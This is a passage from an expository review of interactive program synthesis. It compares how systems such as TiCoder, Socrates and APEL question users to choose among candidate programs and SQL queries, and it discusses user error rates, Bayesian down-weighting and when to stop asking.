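The study probably makes the tool look slightly better than it is. More than 50 other people started the study but didn't finish, so those who did may have been unusually patient. FlashProg's questions can also leave out the right answer, because the software compares only some of the candidate programs. The user then has to highlight the correct text by hand.

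Choosing between outputs works best when the results are short enough to compare at a glance and the user's own data contains the cases that matter. Browsing the candidate programs could reveal a rule that will fail on future data, but only if the user reads and understands their descriptions.

### Approving an output or supplying it

TiCoder, which asks users about tests for code written by a language model, has two versions. In one, the user approves or rejects a proposed output. In the other, the user supplies the correct output. When the user approves or supplies an output, TiCoder keeps only the candidates that produce it. When the user rejects an output, TiCoder removes only the candidates that produce it. The user can also answer "undefined" if the program isn't meant to handle that input, which rules out no candidates.

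Approving or rejecting an output usually gives the software less information than supplying one. If TiCoder asked whether [3, 1, 3, 2] should become [3, 1, 2], "yes" and "no" would be equally likely under the four priors from the earlier example. The answer would provide 1 bit of information, compared with 1.76 bits if the user supplied the output, and a "no" would leave three candidates.

In *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022) nevertheless preferred yes-or-no questions. They argue that these are less work for the user and also suit tests that have no single output to type in. A test of a stack, a list where the last item added is the first removed, can add an item and check that the next one removed is the same. A test of a sorting program can check that the sorted list contains exactly the original items. A user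 can approve either check without working out a result.

Users need the "undefined" answer because language models sometimes propose tests that make no sense, such as one for the square root of −4 in a program that handles only positive numbers. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that ran a function on an empty list and got the highest score of any test for that problem. Out of 80 programs, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. TiCoder ignores crashes when it scores a test, so the score was 8 ÷ 11 = 0.73. But the correct program also crashed on an empty list, so the right answer was "undefined", which didn't rule out any programs.

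The same paper reports a study of 15 Python users, a mix of Microsoft staff and PhD students. For each of three tasks, they saw a description and several short programs, and had to pick the correct program or say that none was correct. The full set for each task had five programs, four of them with bugs that GPT-3.5 had produced. Each participant did one task with no help, one after approving or rejecting two tests, and one after supplying the outputs for two tests. Answering both tests correctly removed one or two of the wrong programs.

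| | No tests | Approve or reject | Supply the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged correctly | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental workload (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Only the improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant. The differences in time were not, but both versions reduced the workload significantly.

The 84% measures both how well people answered the questions and how well they chose among the programs that remained. Two correct answers still left three or four programs, and participants had to find the right one by reading the code or running it. The tests gave them something concrete to try. On one task, everyone answered the tests correctly, but two of those who had supplied outputs still picked the wrong program.

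One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the test list [1, 2, 4, 6], the correct answer is 0, but it is easy to answer 3 by mistake because 3 is the first number missing inside the list. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output approved it, but half of the people who had to supply the output themselves answered 3.

That mistake made success almost impossible, because TiCoder removed every program that returned 0, including the correct one. The participant could then be right only by saying that none of the remaining programs worked. Fakhoury and colleagues conclude that users must be able to skip a question when they are unsure.

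### When the proposed output is wrong

The list test compared people who had seen the right answer with people who had seen none, so it doesn't show that people should approve outputs rather than supply them. We don't know from it what people would have done if TiCoder had proposed the wrong answer, 3. Some of those who thought of 3 on their own would presumably have approved it, and Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that people might not always catch such an error.

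On another task, people did catch wrong outputs. The function was supposed to accept only two groups of lowercase letters joined by an underscore, and TiCoder proposed that it should accept "Hello_world". Everyone who saw this proposal rejected it, while one of the five people who had to supply the answer themselves got it wrong. But the capital H makes this error easy to spot, and an incorrect 3 in the list task has no such visible sign.

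*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) found that people often fail to notice when harder proposals are wrong. In the study, programmers judged postconditions, which are logical statements that should be true of a function's result. They recognized 73.9% of the correct statements as correct, but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. For one function, 92% recognized the correct statement as correct, but only 10% recognized the incorrect one as incorrect. People were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, so asking how sure they were would not have helped much.

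Approval is weak evidence when people approve about 74% of correct statements and 51% of incorrect ones. If half of the proposed statements are correct, an approved statement is correct about 59% of the time. If 90% are correct, approval raises the figure only to 93%. Single outputs are probably easier to judge than logical statements, but the study shows that approval can be weak evidence when people tend to agree.

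This tendency is called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. The report cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. A form that lets users approve with one click but requires them to type a replacement after rejecting would add this kind of effort.

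One possible remedy is to show the candidates' different outputs side by side without marking a favourite, as FlashProg does. Someone who saw both 0 and 3 for the list [1, 2, 4, 6] would have a reason to reread the instructions. The TiCoder study did not test this remedy, which would work only if at least one candidate produced the right output.

### What simulated users leave out

Fakhoury and colleagues also report that TiCoder raised the accuracy of generated code by an average of about 46 percentage points within five questions. That experiment used a simulated user instead of people. The simulated user looked up each answer in the hidden reference solution, so it never made a mistake. The figure is also for the version in which the user supplies outputs, and real people made more errors with that version. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore call their simulated results an upper bound.

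The average gain depends heavily on the language model. The paper lists results for seven models on two sets of short Python exercises, and the average of all those gains is about 34 points rather than 46. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, which were right more often to begin with, gained between 16 and 22 points.

In the simulation, supplying an output helped more than answering an approve-or-reject question. With one of the older models, a single supplied output raised accuracy on one set of exercises from 49% to 77%, while a single approve-or-reject question raised it to 68%. A user who never makes mistakes should supply outputs because they carry more information. The real participants did better when they approved or rejected, by 84% to 64%, although with so few people the difference was not statistically significant. Supplying the output is still the better choice when the answer is easy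 to work out, or when the language model's proposals are likely to be wrong in ways that look right.

### Multiple choice about general behaviour

Some outputs are hard to judge in any of these forms. If a program blurs faces in photos, one crowded picture may require a dozen separate decisions. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called Socrates, in which users answer questions about a type of situation instead. For example, Alice wants to blur every face in her photos except her own. She gives one edited photo as an example, but in it she is also the blonde, smiling person on the far left, so several programs fit.

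Socrates asks her to imagine a photo of three people and say which faces should stay clear. Alice is blonde and smiling but not on the far left. Person X is smiling and on the far left but not blonde. Person Y is blonde but neither smiling nor on the far left.

| Candidate program | Faces left clear | Alice's answer if she wants this |
|---|---|---|
| Blur everyone except Alice | Alice | Only Alice |
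| Blur everyone who is not smiling | Alice and X | Alice and Person X |
| Blur everyone who is not blonde | Alice and Y | Alice and Person Y |
| Blur everyone who is not on the far left | X | None of the above |

Choosing "None of the above" here keeps the fourth program and drops the others, because only the fourth program fits that answer. A user who chose it because every candidate was wrong would end up with the fourth program, which leaves only the person on the far left unblurred.

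Formally, each question has a precondition φ, which describes a class of inputs, and several postconditions ψ₁ to ψₖ, which describe possible results. The notation

{φ} P {ψ}

means that whenever an input satisfies φ, the output of program P satisfies ψ. In the example, φ describes the imaginary photo and each ψ says who stays clear. A question is valid if every candidate satisfies exactly one of the postconditions, so that each answer keeps a different group of candidates and no candidate is left out.

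Barnaby and colleagues measure how useful a question Q is by its disambiguation power. If H is the set of candidates and Hᵢ is the group that answer i would keep, then

DP(Q) = 1 − (size of the largest Hᵢ) ÷ (size of H).

A question's power is the share of candidates that its least helpful answer would rule out. With the four programs above, each answer leaves one, so the power is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. If 100 candidates split into groups of 70, 10, 10 and 10, the power would be 0.3. The formula is the worst-case rule from the previous section, assuming every candidate is equally likely.

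A question can have high power and still be unreadable. Socrates therefore aims for the highest value of

DP(Q) − λ × C(Q),

where C(Q) measures how complicated the question is, for instance by counting its conditions, and λ sets how much that matters. Suppose that λ is 0.05. A question with power 0.75 and nine conditions would score 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30, while one with power 0.5 and three conditions would score 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. Socrates would ask the simpler question even though it rules out fewer programs.

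Searching all possible questions would take too long, so Socrates builds each one in stages:

1. For each pair of candidates, it works out conditions under which their outputs must differ.
2. It combines these into a precondition that separates as many pairs as possible without becoming too long.
3. It groups the candidates by what they do under that precondition, then merges the groups into a few answers of roughly equal size.
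4. For each answer, it looks for the shortest statement that is true of that group's results and false of all the others.
5. A language model, GPT-4o, turns the logic into ordinary English.

The fourth stage keeps the answers short. Suppose three programs all add a column of sums to a table, but one first deletes rows with a negative number in the first column, and another first deletes rows with a zero there. Socrates shows the user a table with two rows, one starting with −1 and the other with 0. The user only has to say whether both rows remain or, if not, which one does. The question leaves out the sums because all three programs compute them the same way.

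When Barnaby and colleagues let Socrates use any precondition that separated two candidates, the questions became simpler, with preconditions about a third shorter, but the number of questions doubled.

### How well the multiple-choice questions worked

In the main experiment, Socrates found the right program in all 157 tasks, which involved tables, nested JSON data, photo editing and photo search. Two rival methods in which users supply outputs succeeded on 76% and 78% of the table and JSON tasks, and a third succeeded on 86% of the photo tasks. Most of the rivals' failures happened because they stopped once the remaining candidate programs agreed on a fixed set of inputs, even though the programs differed on other inputs.

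The score was perfect because the right program was always among the candidates and a simulated user answered every question correctly. Barnaby and colleagues prove that their algorithm always ends with a correct program under these two favourable conditions. The experiment shows that the method is fast enough to use and that the rivals' stopping rule is unsafe, but it cannot show how often a real user would get the right program.

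The better evidence for that is a study of 18 computer science students with programming experience. For each task, they read a description and an example, then answered either Socrates's questions or a rival's questions about outputs.

| Type of task | Correct answers, multiple choice | Correct answers, outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| JSON data | 77.8% | 54.1% |
| Photo editing | 88.2% | 57.9% |
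| Photo search | 92.3% | 57.8% |
| All | 88.5% | 64.1% |

The students took about the same time overall with both forms, but for tables, multiple choice saved them 38 seconds per question, largely because they did not have to type a table.

Many of the mistakes about outputs were clerical. One student miscounted the messages sent to an address and wrote 2 instead of 3. In a photo task, students overlooked a bicycle that was out of focus and partly hidden. Multiple-choice questions avoid such errors by describing the scene in words.

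Another mistake is harder to classify. In a JSON task that involved matching names with ID numbers, the student left out the objects that had no ID, while the reference program kept them and marked the ID as empty. The student's answer might be right for someone who wanted to leave those objects out of their own data. The study measured how well people could apply a task description written by someone else, which is not quite the same as knowing what they themselves want.

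Socrates needed 4.4 questions per task on average, and one wrong answer is enough to eliminate the right program. If mistakes are independent, a person who answers 88.5% of questions correctly will get four in a row right about 61% of the time, compared with 17% for a person who answers 64.1% correctly. On JSON tasks the advantage almost disappears, because Socrates needed 5.6 questions on average and the rival only 2.6. Users would answer every question correctly on about a quarter of those tasks with Socrates and a fifth with the rival. However, the rival picked a wrong program on more than a third of JSON tasks even when every answer was correct.

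The wording of a question may also cause errors. Nothing checks that GPT-4o's English matches the underlying logic, so a user could correctly answer the question shown and still eliminate the correct program. Barnaby and colleagues consider this risk negligible because the questions draw on a small, fixed set of conditions. That seems reasonable for photos and tables, but less so for software whose conditions are hard to put into words.

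Multiple-choice questions about a program's behaviour work better than showing users its output when inputs are large or intricate, as with photos and nested data, or when the program will run on inputs nobody has seen yet. For a list of four numbers, showing the output is probably clearer than describing it.

### Accepting and rejecting parts of the code

Programmers can also give feedback that no example could express. Peleg, Shoham and Yahav (2017), in *Programming Not Only by Example*, asked for a program that finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring letters in a text. At one point the software proposed a program that returned the alphabetically first pair, which fit every example so far. A programmer can see at once that alphabetical order is irrelevant to the task, but with examples alone, they have to invent a text whose most frequent pair comes late in the alphabet, such as "xyzzzy",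 with the output "zz".

Peleg and colleagues' system lets the programmer mark parts of the code directly. "Remove" bans a step or a sequence of steps from all later candidates, "retain" requires it, and "affix" fixes the beginning of the program. The system also shows the result after each step, which helps programmers who do not know the language well.

Users can't remove some unwanted code by giving examples. A program that reverses a list twice gives the same output as one that leaves the list unchanged, so no input can separate them. This matters to a programmer who has to maintain the code, though not to a user who only wants the right output. One participant who could give only examples complained that the software "insists on using take(5) no matter what I do".

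Peleg and colleagues tested the system on 32 developers, most of whom had never used Scala, the language of the programs. One group could only give examples, another could only mark code, and a third could do both.

| | Examples only | Marking code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per round, by task | 71 to 168 seconds | 50 to 61 seconds | 54 to 96 seconds |
| Median number of rounds, by task | 2 to 4 | 8 to 15 | 7.5 to 8 |
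| Correct programs among those accepted | 28 of 32 | 18 of 24 | 24 of 29 |

Marking code made each round faster, but people needed more rounds, and the total time did not change significantly. People who could both mark code and add examples chose to mark code about two-thirds of the time. A program with no suspicious steps can still do the wrong thing, and people who could only mark code accepted wrong programs most often. Peleg and colleagues think this is because this group saw how each program behaved on only the one starting example, while the others saw it on every example they had added.

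Programmers benefit from marking code as well as giving examples, especially when a useless or risky step keeps coming back. People who cannot read the code cannot use this method.

### Who answered the questions

The studies by Fakhoury and colleagues, Barnaby and colleagues, and Peleg and colleagues tested only programmers, as did *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. In the FlashProg study, one of the 29 participants had never programmed. Zhong and colleagues recruited non-programmers but asked them about small databases.

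How well the results carry over to non-programmers probably depends on the form of the question. In the FlashProg study, people with more programming experience did not make significantly fewer errors, which is mildly encouraging for questions about outputs, but nearly everyone in that comparison had some experience. Socrates's questions involve no code, but they require people to reason about imaginary cases and conditions, which computer science students practise all the time.

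TiCoder's result is the hardest to apply to non-programmers. They could answer its questions about lists and text, but the study's participants then chose the final program by reading and running the remaining candidates. A non-programmer would have to accept whichever remaining candidate the software ranked first.

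## Weighing answers that may be wrong: non-programmers and database queries

TiCoder and Socrates both use strict elimination, which drops every candidate that disagrees with the user's answer, so a single mistake can permanently remove the right program. In the main study of non-programmers, described below, people chose the right answer 72% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that the right program remains is about 37% (0.72³) after three questions and 19% after five.

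### Making a candidate less probable instead of dropping it

The alternative is to lower the probability of candidates that disagree with a user's answer without discarding them. Suppose a user asks a database "Who is the youngest person?" and a language model writes three queries. The first returns one person with the lowest age, the second returns everyone with the lowest age, and the third returns the lowest age. Before the user answers, their probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The software shows a tiny table in which Mia and Leo are 19 and Ana is 24, and offers the answers "Mia", "Mia and Leo", "19" and "none of these".

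Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each candidate s after the user gives answer r to a question about input x:

p_new(s) = p_old(s) × P(r | s(x)) ÷ Z.

P(r | s(x)) is the probability that the user would answer r if s(x), the output of candidate s, were correct. Z is the sum of the same product over all candidates, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The formula needs some model of how often users make mistakes. APEL, the system that Zhong and colleagues built for SQL queries, began with a simple one. It assumed that a person knows the right answer with probability 0.7 and otherwise picks an option at random. With four options, a random pick is right a quarter of the time, so the user chooses the right option with probability 0.7 + 0.3/4 = 0.775 and any particular wrong one with probability 0.075. If the user picks "Mia and Leo", the products are

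- first query: 0.5 × 0.075 = 0.0375
- second query: 0.3 × 0.775 = 0.2325
- third query: 0.2 × 0.075 = 0.0150

They add up to 0.285, so the second query's probability rises from 0.3 to 0.2325 ÷ 0.285, or about 0.82. If the user makes the same kind of choice for another small table, the probability rises to about 0.98.

The benefit appears when the user slips. Suppose the user wants everyone with the lowest age but carelessly picks "Mia" the first time:

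| Queries that the answers support, in order | One person | Everyone tied | The age | Left after strict elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answers yet | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | All three |
| Everyone tied | 0.82 for "everyone tied", 0.13 here | 0.82 | 0.05 | Everyone tied |
| Everyone tied, twice | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.01 | Everyone tied |
| One person (a slip) | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.04 | One person |
| One person, then everyone tied | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.02 | None |
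| One person, then everyone tied twice | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.01 | None |

In the second row, the single answer for "everyone tied" leaves the first query with a probability of 0.13. In the last two rows, strict elimination leaves no queries, because the slip removed the right one and the next answer removed the other. With down-weighting, two correct answers outweigh the slip. Each answer multiplies the probability of the query it supports, relative to the others, by about ten (0.775 ÷ 0.075), and a later answer can reverse that.

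Strict elimination is the special case in which the user never makes a mistake. *PleaSQLarify* (Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2026) formulates it as multiplying each candidate's probability by 1 if it agrees with the user's answer and by 0 if it does not. A cruder way to tolerate mistakes needs no estimate of the user's reliability. *Inductive Program Synthesis Over Noisy Data* (2020) describes a search for the simplest program that contradicts at most k of the examples, where k is set in advance.

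Down-weighting corrects random slips much better than shared misreadings. Half of the people who supplied the output for TiCoder's list [1, 2, 4, 6] made the same mistake. If two people in turn made such a mistake, their agreement would count in the formula as strong evidence for the wrong program, which would then look almost certain to be right.

### Eleven students and 240 requests

Zhong and colleagues tested APEL with 11 university students who could not read the queries they were choosing between. The students had never used SQL and were not computer science students or graduates. They watched a 12-minute video that explained the task and how database tables refer to one another, then worked on 240 requests from Spider, a public benchmark that pairs English requests with SQL queries written by experts.

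For each question, a student saw the request, a small database (about eight records on average), and up to six possible results in random order, followed by "none of the above". The software highlighted matching values in different tables and could merge linked tables into one. It asked a student at most three questions about a request, and stopped earlier if one candidate's probability passed 0.9 or if it could not find another useful database.

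Each student answered an average of 1.84 questions about a request. About 2.5 students looked at each request, so the final choice of query was based on four or five answers. Students took one to two hours to complete a batch of 30 requests and earned $15, plus a bonus of up to $10 for accuracy. Each query therefore took five to ten minutes of human time and cost roughly $1.25 to $2.10.

After the students had finished, the researchers replaced the fixed 0.7 with a model of each person's reliability. The probability that annotator a answers at random about database d is

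σ(αₐ + β_d + b).

Here αₐ is higher for people who make more mistakes, β_d is higher for more confusing databases, b is a baseline shared by everyone, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The researchers chose the values that made the students' answers most probable, without using the correct queries. A student who usually agreed with the others and with Codex, the language model that wrote the candidates, therefore counted as more reliable.

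The model predicted which answers were right only slightly better than a flat guess of 72% for every answer (mean squared error 0.185, compared with 0.20). It also tends to rate a careful student as less reliable when that student alone notices a problem that Codex and everyone else missed.

### Accuracy by difficulty

The full method chose a correct query for 75% of the requests, compared with 59% for Codex's first choice. The experts' original queries were also correct 75% of the time. Perfect selection among the candidates would have reached 88%.

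| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct query was among the candidates | 91% | 91% | 92% | 69% | 88% |
| Original experts | 93% | 78% | 63% | 50% | 75% |
| Codex's first choice | 78% | 65% | 43% | 36% | 59% |
| Strict elimination, one student | 75% | 71% | 65% | 49% | 67% |
| Down-weighting, all students | 83% | 80% | 73% | 47% | 75% |

The students helped most on hard requests, where accuracy rose by 30 percentage points. They matched the experts overall, but did better on hard requests and worse on easy ones. On extra-hard requests, the candidates often did not include a correct query. Even when they did, the full method found it only about two-thirds of the time, compared with about nine times in ten on easy requests.

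Strict elimination with one randomly chosen student scored 67% overall. On easy requests it did worse than Codex alone, because Codex's first choice was usually right and a student's mistake could eliminate it. The full method avoided that loss, but it also used answers from more people, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement from 67% to 75% came from down-weighting.

A score of 67% is still higher than it would be if mistakes were independent. In that case, someone who is right 72% of the time would answer every question about a request correctly less than 60% of the time. Mistakes probably cluster on confusing requests. If so, strict elimination does less harm on the other requests, but extra questions help less on the confusing ones, where people are likely to go wrong again.

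### Errors in the experts' queries

APEL's questions exposed mistakes in many of the experts' own queries:

| Request | What the expert's query did | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Who is the youngest person?" | Returned one person | Left out anyone else of the same age |
| "List singer names and number of concerts for each singer" | Listed singers who had given concerts | Left out singers with a count of zero |
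| "How many countries have a republic government form?" | Counted countries labelled exactly "Republic" | Missed "Federal Republic" |
| "Which recording company was founded the earliest?" | Returned the company that recorded the oldest orchestra | The database had founding dates only for orchestras |

These queries run without errors and look reasonable, and the first three give the right result on many databases. But in a list of three singers, anyone can see that one is missing.

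The last mistake was harder for APEL to handle because the right response was that the database does not contain the answer, and APEL did not offer that option. One student noticed the problem anyway and reported it in a comment box.

Some of the experts' errors were more like conventions than oversights. Spider's creators had preferred short, plausible queries because the language models of the time struggled to learn longer ones. The clearest case is ties, where later researchers disagree about whether a query should return one row or all the tied rows. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, accept either result if the request doesn't specify one. Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ARCS*, treat ties as a general setting that the user could choose once, since otherwise nearly every question would count as ambiguous.

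A general setting would save the user many questions, but only if they know about it. Xu and colleagues found that the conventions vary even within Spider. When a request doesn't specify how to handle ties, queries written for Spider return a single row more than 90% of the time. In two older question sets that Spider imported, only 21 of 247 queries do. Someone who cannot read SQL has no way to tell which convention a query follows.

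### How much the 75% shows

Two of APEL's creators used APEL itself to decide which queries were correct. They answered its questions about all 240 requests, discussed their disagreements, and changed 61 of the experts' queries, which is why the experts scored 75%. They kept the original query when a request was ambiguous and recorded a reason for every change. Spider's corresponding author endorsed the corrections.

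Still, this procedure could catch only errors that APEL's small databases revealed. An expert's query that was wrong but gave the right output on those databases stayed in the answer key, and a better query would have counted as wrong. The researchers and the students also answered the same kind of question, so a misleading database could have led both groups to the same mistake. The study is good evidence that the students improved on Codex's first choice, but weaker evidence that they matched experts, who worked without Codex's candidates and partly followed different conventions.

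Codex is also an old model. A current model would raise both the ceiling and the accuracy of the first choice, but the errors left for people to find might be subtler. In a smaller experiment, Zhong and colleagues used GPT-4 to write regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. Asking three questions raised accuracy from 64% to the ceiling of 77%, but the answers came from a simulated user who never made mistakes.

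The most important result for oversight is that about 60 of the 240 queries, a quarter, were still wrong. For roughly half of them, Codex had not produced a correct query at all. For the other half, it had, but the students' answers led to a different one. Better questions and more careful people could help only with these.

The students' feedback suggests why some answers were wrong. Some questions needed tiresome arithmetic, such as adding 170,115 and 50,456. Others showed data that made no sense, such as a table in which ages and birthdays contradicted each other. APEL generated this table because one candidate sorted people by age and another by birthday, and only impossible data could make their results differ. Some students also found the work boring and said they would not do it again. People checking a query for their own use would have more reason to care, but they would not receive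 the $15 a batch that the students were paid.

### When every candidate is wrong

In APEL's formula, an answer of "none of the above" can have almost no effect, even though it should count as evidence that the right program may not be among the candidates. Suppose the screen shows the outputs of all three queries about the youngest person. Whichever query is right, the probability that a user picks "none of the above" by mistake is 0.075. The formula therefore multiplies every candidate's probability by the same number, and after rescaling they stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

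Adding a fourth possibility, that no candidate is right, would fix this. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.12, which is how often Codex failed to produce a correct query in the study, and the three queries share the other 0.88. If the right program's output is not on the screen, the user should choose "none of these" with probability 0.775. One such answer would raise the fourth possibility to

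0.12 × 0.775 ÷ (0.12 × 0.775 + 0.88 × 0.075) ≈ 0.58.

A second would raise it to about 0.94, which is a good reason to reject all three queries and write new ones. APEL asked students who rejected every option what answer they had in mind, but did not use their explanations to update the probabilities.

### Requests with no settled meaning

One of Spider's requests is to count Kyle's friends, but one of APEL's databases had two students called Kyle. Another is for "houses or apartments with more than 1 room", but it is unclear whether the houses also need more than one room. The students taking part could not ask the people who wrote these requests. They were told to report the ambiguity but make their best guess, and some of them spent a long time trying to work out what the writer meant.

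APEL gave a guess as much weight as a confident answer. Zhong and colleagues suggest asking people how sure they are. That could work for an obvious ambiguity like the two Kyles, but it would help less with mistakes that people don't notice.

Someone checking a query for their own use can say what they meant, but they may not have decided what they want in every case. A person who asks for the youngest employee may never have thought about ties until the software shows Mia and Leo, both 19. They then form an intention as they answer, rather than report one they already had. This does no harm if they stick to their decision. But the Bayesian formula assumes that one program was right all along, so it treats a change of mind as a mistake.

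The earlier table shows the effect of this. Suppose the user first picks "Mia", then realizes that ties matter and chooses everyone tied in the next two questions. The right query ends up at 0.86, but would reach 0.98 if the user could withdraw the first answer. Being able to go back matters even more with strict elimination, which would have dropped the right query after the first answer.

Chan and colleagues provide some evidence that people discover new possibilities as they answer questions. Their system groups possible queries by what they do and asks the user about the difference that would provide the most information. It also shows how each answer changes the set of queries. In a study with 12 participants, the system helped people recognize interpretations of a request that they had not anticipated. Some explored widely before they chose, while others narrowed the possibilities early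 or worked backwards from the output they wanted. The study doesn't show how often people changed their intentions after noticing another interpretation.

Human experts often have to clarify requests too. Chan and colleagues cite a collection of 2,459 conversations in which people asked SQL experts for queries. In 31.9% of them, at least one instruction needed clarification.

### Newer systems for database queries

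Since APEL, researchers have improved several steps of the process, but mostly without testing them with non-programmers. One problem is getting a language model to notice that a request has a second meaning. Xu and colleagues give the example of the average rental price per day for two films, one costing $6 for two days and the other $6 for six days. The average of the two daily prices, $3 and $1, is $2.00, but dividing the average price by the average number of days gives $6 ÷ 4 = $1.50. Both calculations are reasonable, and a user who sees only one result would not know there was a choice.

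The researchers tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, on 204 requests of this kind and told them to give any other supported interpretation as well. Even when a model could write both queries correctly, it returned both only 15% to 58% of the time. The models did especially badly on ties, where none returned both interpretations for more than one of 22 requests.

Drawing more samples did not solve the problem. In a test on 55 requests, five samples from the same model included both interpretations for at most 14 of them. A single response from Claude Sonnet 5.5 included both for 34 when the prompt asked for alternatives. APEL drew 4,000 samples with varied prompts, so it would probably find more than five samples did. But the result suggests that asking a model to list the possible meanings first is a better use of computation. Xu and colleagues' method lists the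 meanings, then writes a separate query for each. The share of their ambiguous requests for which it returned every interpretation was 63 percentage points higher than when giving a single answer, and 29 points higher on another benchmark.

Real requests can be ambiguous in several places at once. ARCS, the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, has 311 tasks based on 101 such requests. The system splits each request into its unclear parts and asks a multiple-choice question about each, or offers a slider for a vague number such as a "high" amount. With a simulated user answering, GPT-5 produced the right final query for 57.9% of the tasks and the newer GPT-6 Sol for 51.8%.

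GPT-6 Sol was better than GPT-5 at writing SQL. When the researchers told each model exactly what the user meant, GPT-6 Sol was right 74.6% of the time, compared with 67.5% for GPT-5. But GPT-6 Sol found all the ambiguities in only 40.8% of the tasks, while GPT-5 found them all in 59.2%. GPT-5 found them all more often partly because it raised too many, and it never listed all the real ambiguities without adding others. A real user would have to deal with those unnecessary questions.

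Choosing questions carefully brings a smaller gain. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to choose the next question on 290 Spider requests that the model was unsure about. Choosing by expected information gain led to a correct result 76.6% of the time, compared with 70.1% for random questions. The system uses strict elimination, and its questions can be close to code, such as whether "after 2020" means "> 2020" or "≥ 2020". A small table of employees with their joining dates would probably be easier for a non-programmer.

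The closest successor to APEL, *Data-aware candidate selection in NL2SQL translation via small separating instances* (Kikot, Shulgin and Xu, 2026), replaces the person with a language model. Its method takes a few rows from the real database on which two queries disagree. The model answers the request from those rows, and the method chooses the query that gives the same answer. Real rows avoid the impossible data that confused APEL's students. They can also reveal mistakes that made-up data might hide, such as a query that searches for "East Bohemia" in a database that spells it "east Bohemia".

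When there were only two candidate queries, the method clearly beat three existing ways of choosing between them. With more candidates, it did no better than choosing the most common result, and one of the other methods beat it. The main obstacle was that the model misread the rows. Like students, it could give wrong answers even when the database was tiny. In one example with two bank clients, only one of whom had a credit card, it wrongly included both in 23% to 35% of attempts, depending on the data format.

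Software can also produce the wrong query after the user has answered correctly. *AmbiSQL* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates, on 40 ambiguous requests, a system that asks multiple-choice questions and then rewrites the request to include the answers. Xu and colleagues tested two other ways of rewriting requests and found that they often dropped something else, such as a formula or a column. Leaving the request unchanged and adding the user's choice as one extra sentence produced the right query 80.7% of the time, while the two kinds of rewriting did worse by 8.5 and 10.5 percentage points. A user who could not read the query would have no reason to suspect a new mistake after answering correctly.

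*Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) studied people who could read the SQL a model wrote for them, but did not establish whether they notice when a query runs and returns a wrong answer. It also proposes a study of people who cannot read the query, to find out whether they become overconfident and whether they can check it some other way.

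## When to stop asking, and what has been shown by then

None of APEL's reasons for stopping (three questions asked, a probability above 0.9, or no other useful database) shows that the chosen query is right. Systems that question users generally stop for one of four reasons, and each supports a different conclusion:

| Why the software stops | What that establishes | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
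| One candidate is left | Every other candidate contradicts an answer | The right program was never a candidate, or a mistaken answer removed it |
| One candidate's probability passes a threshold | That candidate is probably right, if the starting probabilities were realistic | The starting probabilities favoured a wrong program |
| No distinguishing input turns up | The remaining candidates agree wherever the software looked | They disagree somewhere else |
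| The question budget runs out | Nothing about the program | Other candidates fit the answers equally well |

Having one candidate left means little if there was only one to begin with. Jiang and colleagues' 50 programs per problem fell into at most 1.5 groups on average, so on at least half of the problems all 50 behaved alike on the inputs tried. On those problems, the software would have stopped without asking the user anything.

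### Stopping at a probability

Ji and colleagues designed EpsSy, an algorithm that accepts a small risk of error in exchange for fewer questions. With the limit set at 5%, it stops once one program's probability exceeds 95%. It also stops when the leading program has matched the user's answers to enough hard questions, meaning inputs for which at least half of the sampled programs give a different output from the leading one. A wrong program would match the answer to one such question about half the time, and to five in a row about 3% of the time. On 166 problems with a simulated user, EpsSy needed 10% to 16% fewer questions than SampleSy, which continues until no question can distinguish the remaining candidates. EpsSy returned a wrong program 0.60% of the time.

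Those candidates came from restricted languages. A threshold worked much less well when language models supplied both the candidates and the starting probabilities. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, Chan and Cotterell (2026) gave six small open models one example of what a hidden Python function does, without its name or a description. Their software then asked for further outputs, which were never wrong because they came from the hidden function. It stopped once a group of candidates that behaved alike held more than half the probability, usually after one or two questions.

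Depending on the model, 34% to 63% of all runs passed the threshold with a wrong program and 17% to 33% with a correct one. The program was correct in only 28% to 48% of the runs that passed. In most of the other runs, no candidate fitted the answers, so the software could at least detect that it had failed.

In theory the figure should have been above 50%. Chan and Cotterell prove that if the starting probabilities are accurate, the final probability equals the chance that the chosen program matches the right one on the inputs used for comparison. But the models were overconfident, and the most probable group was the right one far less often than its probability suggested. The final check also looked for failures on inputs not used for comparison. Stronger models would probably do better, but a threshold of 0.9 is useful only if someone has measured how often programs at 0.9 are right.

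Asking more questions does not necessarily correct for bad starting probabilities. In the same analysis, the software settles on a wrong group exactly when that group started with a higher probability than the right one and fits every answer given. Only asking about an input on which the two groups differ can change the result.

### Stopping when nothing separates the candidates

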